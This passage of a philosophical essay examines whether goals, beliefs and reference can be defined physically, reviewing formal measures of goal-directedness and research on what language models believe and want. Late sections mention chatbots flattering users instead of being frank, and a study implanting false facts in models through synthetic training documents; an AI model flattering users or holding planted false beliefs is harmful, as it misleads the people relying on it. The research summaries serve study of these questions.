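The examples of blind people and the paralysed person can't settle this disagreement. Blind people have had a lifetime of direct contact with objects through touch, hearing and movement, and the paralysed person may have moved and seen in the past. The terminal-only program is a more extreme case, but it inherits structures designed for controlling cameras and arms, which may explain why Sloman finds it plausible that the program understands the messages. There would be less reason to think that a program without those structures understood them.

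If a theory and some causal contact are enough to give a concept its content, they may also be enough to define it. The theory relates the concept to others, and Lewis's method turns such a theory into definitions. Sloman's best reply is that theories of this kind are never finished. Early geneticists treated the gene as an indivisible unit, but in the 1950s Seymour Benzer showed that recombination can divide one. Biologists took this as a discovery about genes. If the entire earlier theory had defined the word, they would have had to conclude that there were no genes. Lewis allowed for this by requiring only that something fit most of the theory, or come closer to fitting it than anything else does. This makes the definition vague, but Sloman says that theoretical concepts are always partly indeterminate, so he can't object to a definition of "threat" merely because it is vague.

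## Goals in machines: definitions in mathematics and causal models

Computer scientists have recently proposed exact definitions of what it is for a system to pursue a goal. Many of them want to find out whether the systems they build have dangerous, unintended goals, but their definitions also directly address what attempting is. Most of the definitions use only probabilities, causes and functions, which all belong to the physical vocabulary.

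Most of these definitions use two technical terms. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and a system maximises the function if its actions make that number as high as possible on average. Neither a rule nor a list of numbers implies a mind. The hard part is to say when a physical system has a utility function, and which one it has.

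### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two ways of predicting what a system will do. A "device" hypothesis connects inputs directly to outputs, as in "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An "agent" hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for reaching it. Let M_d be the probability that all the device hypotheses together give to the observed behaviour, and M_g the probability that the agent hypotheses give to it. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

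P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The calculation needs a record of the system's inputs and outputs, a model of its environment, a list of possible devices, a list of possible goals, and a weight for each item on the lists.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. Each possible device chose its moves according to the last move and what was in the next cell. Each number in the table is the negative natural logarithm of M_d or M_g, so a lower number means a better prediction.

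| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for the magenta balloon, then went to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent hypotheses as under the device hypotheses. The triangle also counted as an agent when it took a roundabout route to the blue balloon, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

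The results depend on the lists. The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals in that test. If goals cannot change, the agent score is 92.1 and the triangle counts as a device. The triangle that turned at walls might have been trying to avoid them, but avoiding walls was not on the list of goals.

The distinction between agents and devices weakens if we try to remove this choice by including every hypothesis that a computer could follow and giving shorter ones more weight. A program that works out the best actions for any goal can turn every agent hypothesis into a device hypothesis. Because this program has a fixed length, the agent description can have only a limited advantage, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs too, but then everything might look like an agent, because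 the time their agents spend planning isn't counted. They suggest correcting for this with an extra penalty on complicated goals. They call the resulting probability subjective, since it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

### Systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They object that a definition based only on what a system actually does may count a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as an agent trying to stop the water. Under their definition, the rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

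Their main example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side of it. The mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, or made the ice so slippery that the mouse usually went the wrong way, a mouse trying to get cheese would start going left.

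To make this exact, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable. "Object-level" variables describe one trial, such as the mouse's choice and where it ends up. "Mechanism" variables describe how the object-level variables depend on one another, such as how slippery the ice is and what rule the mouse follows. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and sees whether the mouse's rule changes too.

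Such experiments can also distinguish ends from means. Suppose the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. This kind of test also helps show what Scheffler's cat is waiting for at a hole, given that it would go to either a mouse or a bowl of cream. The cat would stop waiting at holes if mice stopped coming out of them, but it waits there even though cream never comes out.

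Kenton and colleagues prove that these experiments correctly identify every decision in a system and the outcomes it aims at. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents always choose optimally after a change and that experimenters can set the mechanisms however they like. Under weaker assumptions, the method may find decisions where there are none.

Part of the definition may be circular, because the mouse has to be *aware* of the change. Kenton and colleagues explain awareness in terms of learning over repeated trials, which a physical definition can include. But someone then has to decide how much of a system's history to include. An existing thermostat will not adapt if an engineer connects it to a cooler instead of a heater. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.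 Similarly, a program that has finished learning usually isn't an agent by this definition, but its training process is. Wright's account of goals also depends on why a system came to behave as it does.

The observer also chooses the variables. A chess program that searches ahead will play the same way if the players agree on new rules, but differently if someone edits its stored copy of the rules. Whether it adapts therefore depends on whether the stored copy is among the mechanisms that the experimenter may change.

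### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A system's policy is goal-directed with respect to a utility function U to the extent that we can predict it better by supposing that it pursues U than by guessing at random. The system may pursue U badly, so for each level of success they consider the policy that achieves that level but is otherwise as random as possible. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision with n possible actions,

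MEG = max E[ln q(action) − ln(1/n)],

where q is one of these model policies, E is the average over what the system really does, and "max" means that we use the model that predicts best.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and moves towards it 90% of the time. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. In the model policies, the probability of moving towards the cheese is

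e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how strongly U guides the choice. The best model has β = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which makes this probability 0.9. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325.

A random guess gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always moves towards it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

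A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because the model with β = −ln 3 predicts it equally well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and defend it by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. They use the unsigned score for simplicity, but suggest that it could be made negative whenever a system does worse than chance, which would give this mouse −0.37. Under the unsigned measure, a program that plays the counter game to lose gets the same score for goal-directedness towards winning as one that plays to win.

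If nobody knows the utility function, one can choose some variables, such as whether the mouse gets cheese, and use whichever function of them predicts behaviour best. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on an agent that crosses a grid to a goal region while wind pushes it towards a cliff. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the agent's score for the goal of reaching it fell, because a larger region is easier to reach. But the score for the best-predicting utility function stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the goal of reaching any square in the region, for which its policy was optimal.

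The measure can also fail to distinguish means from ends. An intermediate state screens off an outcome from a system's actions when, once the state is known, the actions give no further information about the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. Kenton's experiments handle this better because they can break the link between the intermediate state and the outcome.

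The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. A system may also score low only because nobody measured the variable its goal concerns. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a score measures evidence of goal-directedness, and that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

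*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese, so it scores 0, the same as a mouse that is wandering about. The cat at the empty mousehole raises the same problem. To tell the two mice apart, we have to consider what they would do in a grid with cheese, as Kenton's definition allows.

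A system may also perform badly because it lacks ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) summarises a 2025 measure by Tom Everitt and others that accounts for this. As Rajcic and Søgaard explain it, researchers first test the system's abilities separately, then work out how well it could do if it used them fully. Everitt's group found that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance.

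### Many interpretations of one machine

None of these measures says what a system believes. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define having beliefs and goals together. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters.) An interpretation of a machine matches each of its internal states with probabilities for some hidden facts, and also gives it a goal. The machine is an agent relative to an interpretation if it meets two conditions:

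1. Whenever an input changes the machine's internal state, the probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires.
2. The machine's output is always the best one for the goal, given those probabilities.

Checking these conditions requires a complete description of how the machine's internal states change, but no description of its surroundings.

A simple box shows how much freedom this leaves. The box contains a counter that starts at zero, goes up by one at each high click and goes down by one at each low click. An arrow on the box points left if the counter is above zero and right otherwise. At least three interpretations meet both conditions:

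- Food is on the left or the right, and each click indicates the correct side with probability 3/4, a high click meaning left. When the counter is at n, the box believes that the odds of food on the left are 3ⁿ to 1. It wants to point at the food.
- The same, except that each click is correct with probability 9/10 and the odds are 9ⁿ to 1.
- A high click means that food is probably on the *right*, and the box wants to point away from the food.

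The conditions exclude some interpretations. For example, if the clicks are independent and equally reliable, the odds can't triple at the first high click and only double at the next. But the conditions leave open how confident the box is, and even whether it is seeking food or avoiding it. They also require only that its beliefs be consistent, so the box may be in an empty room where the clicks mean nothing.

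McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how far the problem extends when we know only a system's policy. They pair the system with an imaginary environment in which "success" may occur at each step. The environment represents the system's beliefs, and success represents its goal. We may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system if no other policy would make success more likely in that environment.

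They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible whatever the system does, every policy is equally good, including a stone's. One could also require a goal and set of beliefs for which the system's policy is the *only* best one. But the systems that meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, meaning those that never act at random. If choosing randomly between two actions is a best policy, the actions must be equally good, so always taking one of them would do just as well. This argument can fail if the system has limited memory. A marble in a bowl is deterministic in this sense, so the requirement doesn't distinguish it from a cat.

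Interpretations of the same system can differ on whether it should take account of not having succeeded yet. Since success only has to happen once, the system's choices matter only if it hasn't happened already. McGregor and colleagues show that we can always interpret the system as assuming that it hasn't succeeded yet, even though it never observes success. But we can also choose a different environment, in which every policy has the same chance of success as before, and have the system's attributed beliefs follow the ordinary Bayes' rule instead.

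McGregor and colleagues see the number of interpretations as a strength of their theory, because they agree with Dennett that the intentional stance is optional. They aim to define what it is to behave *as if* one had goals, and leave open whether really having goals requires anything more, but a definition of attempting does require more.

### Goals and mistakes

People make mistakes, which gives an interpreter even more freedom. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a "planner" p, which turns wants into a policy π and includes all her biases and limitations. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is trivial, since p can be a planner that produces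 π whatever the person wants. So even a complete description of how someone would act in every situation is compatible with her wanting anything.

Consider a chess player who carelessly loses her queen. Her behaviour as a whole fits each of these pairs:

- She wants nothing, and moves as she does regardless.
- She is perfectly rational and wants to make exactly the moves she makes, so she wanted to lose her queen.
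- She is perfectly *irrational*, always choosing what she wants least, and wants not to make the moves she makes.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as Lewis did when he preferred plus to quus, would favour the absurd pairs. Each is hardly more complicated than the policy itself, whereas a realistic account has to describe the player's biases and her goals separately. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the realistic account also produces an opposite account of about the same complexity. How simple a pair is depends on the language used to describe it, but they argue that these results should hold in any reasonable language.

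Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't supply. They compare this with Hume's view that no "ought" follows from an "is". Davidson would agree that we can't attribute desires without assuming some degree of rationality. But the result also shows that maximising rationality doesn't solve the problem, because an interpretation that treats people as perfectly rational can't count anything they do as a blunder.

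The argument assumes that we know only the person's policy, but a reductionist can also examine the mechanism that produces it. If a program stores its goal separately from the procedure that plans for it, an engineer can change the stored goal. If the behaviour then changes, the engineer can rule out the planner that ignores the goal it is given. No such experiment can rule out the reversed pair, because reversing both the planner and its goal gives the same behaviour for every goal the engineer might store, just as the two programs for the counter game behaved the same way with opposite signs. For these programs, the choice of sign seems to be only a matter of description. In a person, other facts might settle it, such as which outcomes make her repeat what she did. Armstrong and Mindermann could call the use of such facts another normative assumption, while a reductionist could call it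 part of the definition of wanting.

### Goals of a system's own

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also argues that behaviour isn't enough to identify an agent, because a system may behave like one while working quite differently inside.

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) compares two such systems from an experiment in which simulated creatures evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced perfect players. In some of their tiny networks, signals passed only forwards from the sensors to the motors, while in others the hidden elements also affected each other. She argues that only the second kind of network is a single causal whole, and that whether a goal matters to the system itself depends on what the system is, not on what it does.

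This requirement is physical, so a reductionist could add it to a definition of attempting, but it doesn't determine *which* goal a system has. Albantakis grants that the integrated creature's two-element "brain" could at best distinguish something like "same" from "different". The goal of catching small blocks was her own description of the experiment's rule for selecting creatures. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a more definite answer, that the most basic goal of a self-maintaining system is to go on existing as such a system. A designer doesn't have to assign that goal, but the proposal doesn't help with a chess program, which doesn't need to maintain itself.

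### Frames of reference

Every definition so far has required somebody to choose something. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from four conditions for agency. An agent must be separate from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice:

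- *The boundary.* A stick that someone is holding can be part of the person or part of the environment, an example they credit to the physicist Niels Bohr.
- *The causal variables.* A system may be the source of its actions in one causal model and not in another, as Kenton's group acknowledged.
- *What counts as a meaningful goal.* A rock rolling down a hill could have the goal of rolling down it, and a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of giving that output.
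- *What counts as adapting.* A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes.

Together these choices make up a "reference frame", and Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has agency only relative to a frame.

This need not trouble a reductionist, because velocity also depends on a frame of reference and is still a physical quantity. If a train moves at 20 metres per second, a passenger walking forwards at one metre per second relative to the train moves at 21 metres per second relative to the ground. "This thermostat steers towards 20 degrees, given this boundary and these variables" could likewise have an exact physical definition, even if "this thermostat is an agent" is incomplete.

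The comparison works best for boundaries and variables, but even there it is imperfect. Physicists have a rule for converting velocities from one frame to another, which in this case is to add 20. Nobody has a similar rule for agency, and Abel and colleagues say they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof of their claim. Deciding what counts as a meaningful goal is a bigger problem. The frame is physical if a goal counts as meaningful when it predicts behaviour better than chance by some stated amount, but if the test is whether we find the goal useful, the definition still refers to people and their purposes.

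Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and whether a tennis player wants to win or to win by a certain margin. They also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

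The difficulty of the calculation is a weak reason to deny objectivity, since physicists can't calculate the motion of every molecule in a gas either. How well a stated model fits a system is also objective, whoever chose the model. The question about cheese and hunger is harder to answer. It is the same problem as whether a frog's signal means "food" or "fly", and MacDermott's grid showed that the goal that predicts best may be narrower than the intended one. Experiments, such as offering the mouse bread, can settle some of these questions. If two goals predict the same behavior in every possible experiment, there may be no fact about which one the mouse has.

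### Finding the belief when the goal is known

In *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to mathematicians, Levine (2026) treats exact definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work still to be done. He offers two starting points. The first treats an agent as maximising expected utility. The second, from neuroscience, treats it as a predictor whose goal is a probability distribution g over what it will observe. For example, a creature that assigns high probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees finds being cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. The approaches are closely related, since the logarithm of g can serve as a utility function, but the predictor also values information for its own sake.

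Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Everitt about agents whose utility function we already know and that, unlike the thermostat connected to a cooler, continue to do well when experimenters change how their environment works. Such an agent's choices reveal an approximately correct causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. In a simple case, a doctor has to choose between two treatments without knowing which of two types of illness a patient has. Suppose treatment A cures a proportion a of type 1 patients and nobody else, and treatment B cures a proportion b of type 2 patients and nobody else. An experimenter tells the doctor that the probability of type 1 is α, then gradually raises α. If the doctor only wants to cure as many patients as possible, she should switch from B to A when

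αa = (1 − α)b.

If she switches at α = 0.4, then a/b = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so she acts as if treatment A works 1.5 times as well for its patients as B does for its own. By combining many such switching points, Richens and Everitt can recover a whole causal model. But Levine stresses that the theorem doesn't show whether or how the agent represents the model internally. He also says it is an open problem how many experiments are needed if each one reveals only a single choice.

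The method depends on knowing what the doctor wants. She would also switch at 0.4 if she thought the treatments equally effective but cared one and a half times as much about curing type 1 patients. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour. Inferring a goal also requires strong assumptions. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent can see everything relevant and acts optimally in any new environment the experimenter designs. The doctor doesn't meet the first condition, because she can't see which illness her patients have.

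## Reference, belief and desire in language models

We could tell what the mouse on the ice wanted only from how it moved. A language model writes sentences, and if they mean what they appear to mean, we can read what the model thinks instead of inferring it from its behaviour. But a parrot also produces sentences, and we don't rely on those to tell us what it thinks. We therefore need to know whether a model's words are about anything before we use them as evidence of what it believes or wants.

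A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a vector, or list of numbers. The network uses these vectors to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Suppose it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 after "The capital of France is", and the text continues with "Paris". The training procedure then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that probability higher. After training on hundreds of billions of words, tokens that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. Developers usually then train the model on people's judgements of its answers.

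### Ants, Luke and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two patterns that look alike. Some ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that reads "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to someone. Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything.

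The only thing Luke has read about Peano is one mistaken sentence, and the person who best fits his beliefs is Gödel. Those beliefs therefore can't explain why Luke refers to Peano when he uses the name. On the causal theory of names, a form of externalism about reference, he refers to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Reference can also depend on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points to an elm and says "beech", she is mistaken, because her word refers to whatever trees experts apply it to.

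A language model trained on the sentence that Luke read might also write that Peano proved incompleteness. A sceptic will compare the model to the ants, because it has only received strings of symbols, and the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that people wrote those strings and used "Peano" to refer to Peano, which is true even if the model, like Luke, has no access to that history.

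If they are right, what a model's words refer to isn't fixed by the model alone. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, the two planets' books could have been identical. Two models trained on those books in the same way would have identical weights, but "water" would refer to H2O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's. An engineer couldn't discover the difference by inspecting the models.

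Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They don't claim to have proved that the words refer, and they consider two reasons for saying that a model doesn't belong. One is that members must draw the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree. This is not a great obstacle, because models are best at learning relations between words.

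The other is that a speaker must *intend* to refer. This could mean only that Luke intends, perhaps without ever thinking about it, to use the name as others do. It can't mean that he must intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, since he would then be referring to Gödel. A small child can intend to use a name as others do, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that their view doesn't follow directly from externalism, because someone can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing about its nature. So Luke's ignorance isn't evidence that he could refer without an intention.

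This objection is sound, and it creates a problem for reductionists. If a word refers only when someone intends it to, we can't define reference physically without also defining intending physically. One can avoid this for words that a machine merely copies, since "Peano" in a photocopied encyclopaedia still refers to Peano because of what the encyclopaedia's author intended. But a model also writes sentences nobody has written before. Mandelkern and Linzen mention a proposal by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald that doesn't require models to be members of our community. On this view, models' words refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training data is intelligible.

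Mandelkern and Linzen end with an imaginary man, Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He eventually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would probably say that he refers to Peano. This is good evidence that a speaker doesn't need to have perceived the things he refers to. But Izzy has a human brain and wants to get out, so the example doesn't show that a system without a human brain or desires could refer.

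### The vector grounding problem

The words a language model produces might refer because of how people have used them, even if nothing inside the model is about anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the model's internal states are about anything too. Harnad's symbol grounding problem seems to arise for neural networks as well, because they relate vectors only to other vectors.

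Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that a camera would solve the problem. They imagine that millions of people wear an implant from birth that records everything they perceive and every movement they make. Engineers train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feeling of a kick, but it would never have seen or kicked anything. Like a language model, it would have learned only from records of other people's contact with the world. Linking words to stored sensations connects representations to each other, and we would still have to explain what the sensations represent. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the relevant kind of grounding is a direct connection to things in the world, but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

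A model's vectors can also match the structure of what its words describe. In a 2022 experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 the names of some colours with the numbers that computers use to display them. GPT-3 then did well at producing the numbers for other colour names. So the arrangement of its colour words resembled the arrangement of colours, although it had learned only from text. But Newman's objection applies, because a matching structure is too easy to find. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and also require a causal connection that carries information and a history that gives the system a function.

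They argue that language models can meet the first condition through people. Most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it because we have heard or read about it from others, and training text connects a model to uranium in the same way. The model depends on people for how its states came to be about uranium, but it doesn't follow that those states are about uranium only when somebody interprets them that way.

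The second condition is harder to meet. When a model learns to predict text, the correct token is whichever one comes next, even if the sentence is false. A model that predicts "Peano" in Luke's sentence has therefore performed its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback changes this. People rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the model to score well with that network. This gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false statement counts as a failure, as a theory of meaning requires.

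People can only reward what they *think* is true, however. If everyone who ranks the answers shares a misconception, the model will learn to repeat it. One could therefore say that the model's function is to produce answers that people approve of, whether or not they are true. Choosing between "true" and "approved" here is like choosing between "food" and "something small, dark and moving" in the case of the frog. This is less of a problem when developers train a model on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that must run. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later blog post that models are now more often part of systems that use tools. An agent that tries to book a flight that doesn't exist will fail, whatever anyone thinks of its answer.

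A more basic difficulty is that the people who rank the answers read them as English, so they judge an answer about uranium by what "uranium" already means to them. The argument can therefore explain why a false statement is the *model's* mistake, but not where the sentence gets its meaning. For that, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on the first condition, the chain that runs through human speakers. This is reasonable as an account of language models but incomplete as a reduction, because it doesn't say in physical terms what the human speakers mean.

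### Ratings of roses

Concept empiricists would expect a model that has only read about roses to be missing something. Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025). They had several models rate 4,442 words that appear in two existing collections of human ratings, then compared the results. In one collection, 829 people rated features such as how pleasant a thing is and how easy it is to imagine. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, and through actions with each of five parts of the body.

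GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini came closest to people on the features that have little to do with the senses or movement. They did worse on the sensory features and worst on the motor ones. Models that had learned from images as well as text resembled people more on the features related to vision. All four models are now old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. But the result for images is a good reason to think that the kind of training data mattered, and not only the size of the model.

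The experiment gives some support to the view that text leaves out part of what people know about roses, but it doesn't show that a model's word "rose" fails to mean *rose*. Someone born without a sense of smell would also give unusual ratings, and she could still order a dozen roses. As with blind people's knowledge of colour, her associations would be different, but she would be talking about the same thing as everyone else. Even a perfect match with the human ratings wouldn't show that a model's words referred to anything, since a printed table of the averages would match them too.

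### What a chatbot wants

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, distinguishes three philosophical views of belief. On the first, whether a system believes something depends on how it is disposed to act. On the second, it depends on whether the system has certain internal representations. The third is Dennett's intentional stance, which Ward adopts because it allows him to describe behaviour precisely without claiming that machines really have mental states.

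Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to a chatbot in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*. An interpretationist answers this question by asking which hypothesis about the chatbot's desires best explains what it does. When someone asks about a popular myth, a good chatbot will often correct it, although websites constantly repeat the myth and repeating it would be a likelier continuation. The hypothesis that the chatbot wants to help the user explains this better than the hypothesis that it wants to predict the next word, which it was first trained to do. The hypothesis that it wants the user's approval explains the correction equally well, so we need a case where helping the user and pleasing him may require different answers, such as when he shows it a terrible poem that he is proud of.

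A model's training doesn't settle which hypothesis is right because, as Ward points out, a system trained with rewards may not adopt the reward as its goal. He also notes that language models sometimes respond differently because of irrelevant features of the prompt. If a chatbot is frank about the poem when the request ends in a full stop and flatters the poet when it doesn't, neither desire explains much. Ward would attribute agency to a system to the extent that it adapts robustly in many environments to achieve coherent goals.

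In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for this kind of coherence directly. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for a utility function that fitted the choices. To fit such a function, a model that prefers A to B and B to C, for example, should also prefer A to C. The choices of larger models fitted better than those of smaller ones. This is evidence of a real pattern in the models' answers to a questionnaire, but those answers may not match how the models would act, just as people can answer consistently about how much they would donate to charity and then not donate.

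Ward also reports an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky decisions, using examples that never mentioned risk-taking. When asked, the models could describe this tendency. This slightly resembles the knowledge without observation that Anscombe described, but knowing that one tends to take risks is different from knowing one's purpose in taking a particular risk.

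### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Representationalists want to find the states that produce the answers. The usual tool is a probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's internal activity. If the activity while the model processes a sentence is h₁, h₂ and so on, the probe calculates

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and classifies the sentence as one the model "thinks true" if the result is positive. Researchers choose the numbers w and b so that the probe gives the right answers for a list of sentences whose truth they know.

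A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested some early probes and found that they failed to generalise in basic ways, for example from plain statements to their negations. A probe that counts both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true has probably found something like how often the words occur together. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein therefore proposed four requirements for an internal state to count as something like a belief:

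- *Accuracy.* It should generally match the truth on subjects where we would expect the model to be well informed.
- *Coherence.* If it gives a claim a probability of 0.8, it should give the negation about 0.2.
- *Uniformity.* The model should represent truth in the same way for geography as for cooking.
- *Use.* The model must use the state in producing its output.

The last requirement, use, matters most to a reductionist. A thermometer taped to a computer contains accurate information, but the computer's output doesn't depend on it. To test for use, researchers can change the state and see whether the output changes as it should, much as changing the stored number in the counter game changed the program's move. These standards don't define belief in physical terms by themselves, because they mention truth and which claims the state is about. They presuppose that someone has matched the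 model's states with claims, which was also the difficult part of Chisholm's problem.

Stewart Slocum and colleagues applied similar tests in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They implanted false facts in models and measured how "deeply" the models believed them by checking whether a model used a fact in reasoning several steps away from it, whether it held on to the fact when challenged, and whether probes could distinguish the fact from what the model had learned in the ordinary way. Stating the fact in a prompt or editing the weights in a few places worked poorly. Training the model on many artificial documents that took the fact for granted often worked. But when the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world, the belief was fragile and the model represented it differently from ordinary knowledge.

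This is close to how Davidson thought we attribute beliefs to people. A claim doesn't count as a belief if the model repeats it but never uses it, or if the model abandons it as soon as it conflicts with other things the model has learned. The experiment suggests that we can apply such standards to a machine's internal states as well as its behaviour, though the researchers still had to decide which inferences a believer ought to draw.

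In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes and their contents, such as a goal of crossing a river and a probability of 0.7 that the bridge is open. This is more ambitious than finding internal features that respond to particular things, such as a certain bridge, which researchers can already do. A feature for the bridge doesn't show whether the system believes that the bridge is open, wants it to be open or is merely considering the possibility. Building such a log for every possible state of a system would require a general rule for deriving its attitudes from its physical states, which would be very close to what the reductionist is looking for.

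### A model that plays characters

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), suggest that we are asking about the wrong thing. Suppose a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot, which says it has thought of an object. The user gives up, and the chatbot says the object was a mouse. If the user regenerates that answer, the chatbot may say it was a cat. The chatbot never chose an object, because at each step the model only continues the conversation in a way that fits what came before, and many continuations fit. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to playing a role, except that the model maintains many possible characters at once.

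On this view, the *character* believes it is thinking of a mouse, in the same sense that Hamlet believes he has seen a ghost. Attributing the belief to the model would be a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to attribute Hamlet's beliefs to the actor. This explains the guessing game well, and also why a model can defend a position in one conversation and attack it in the next.

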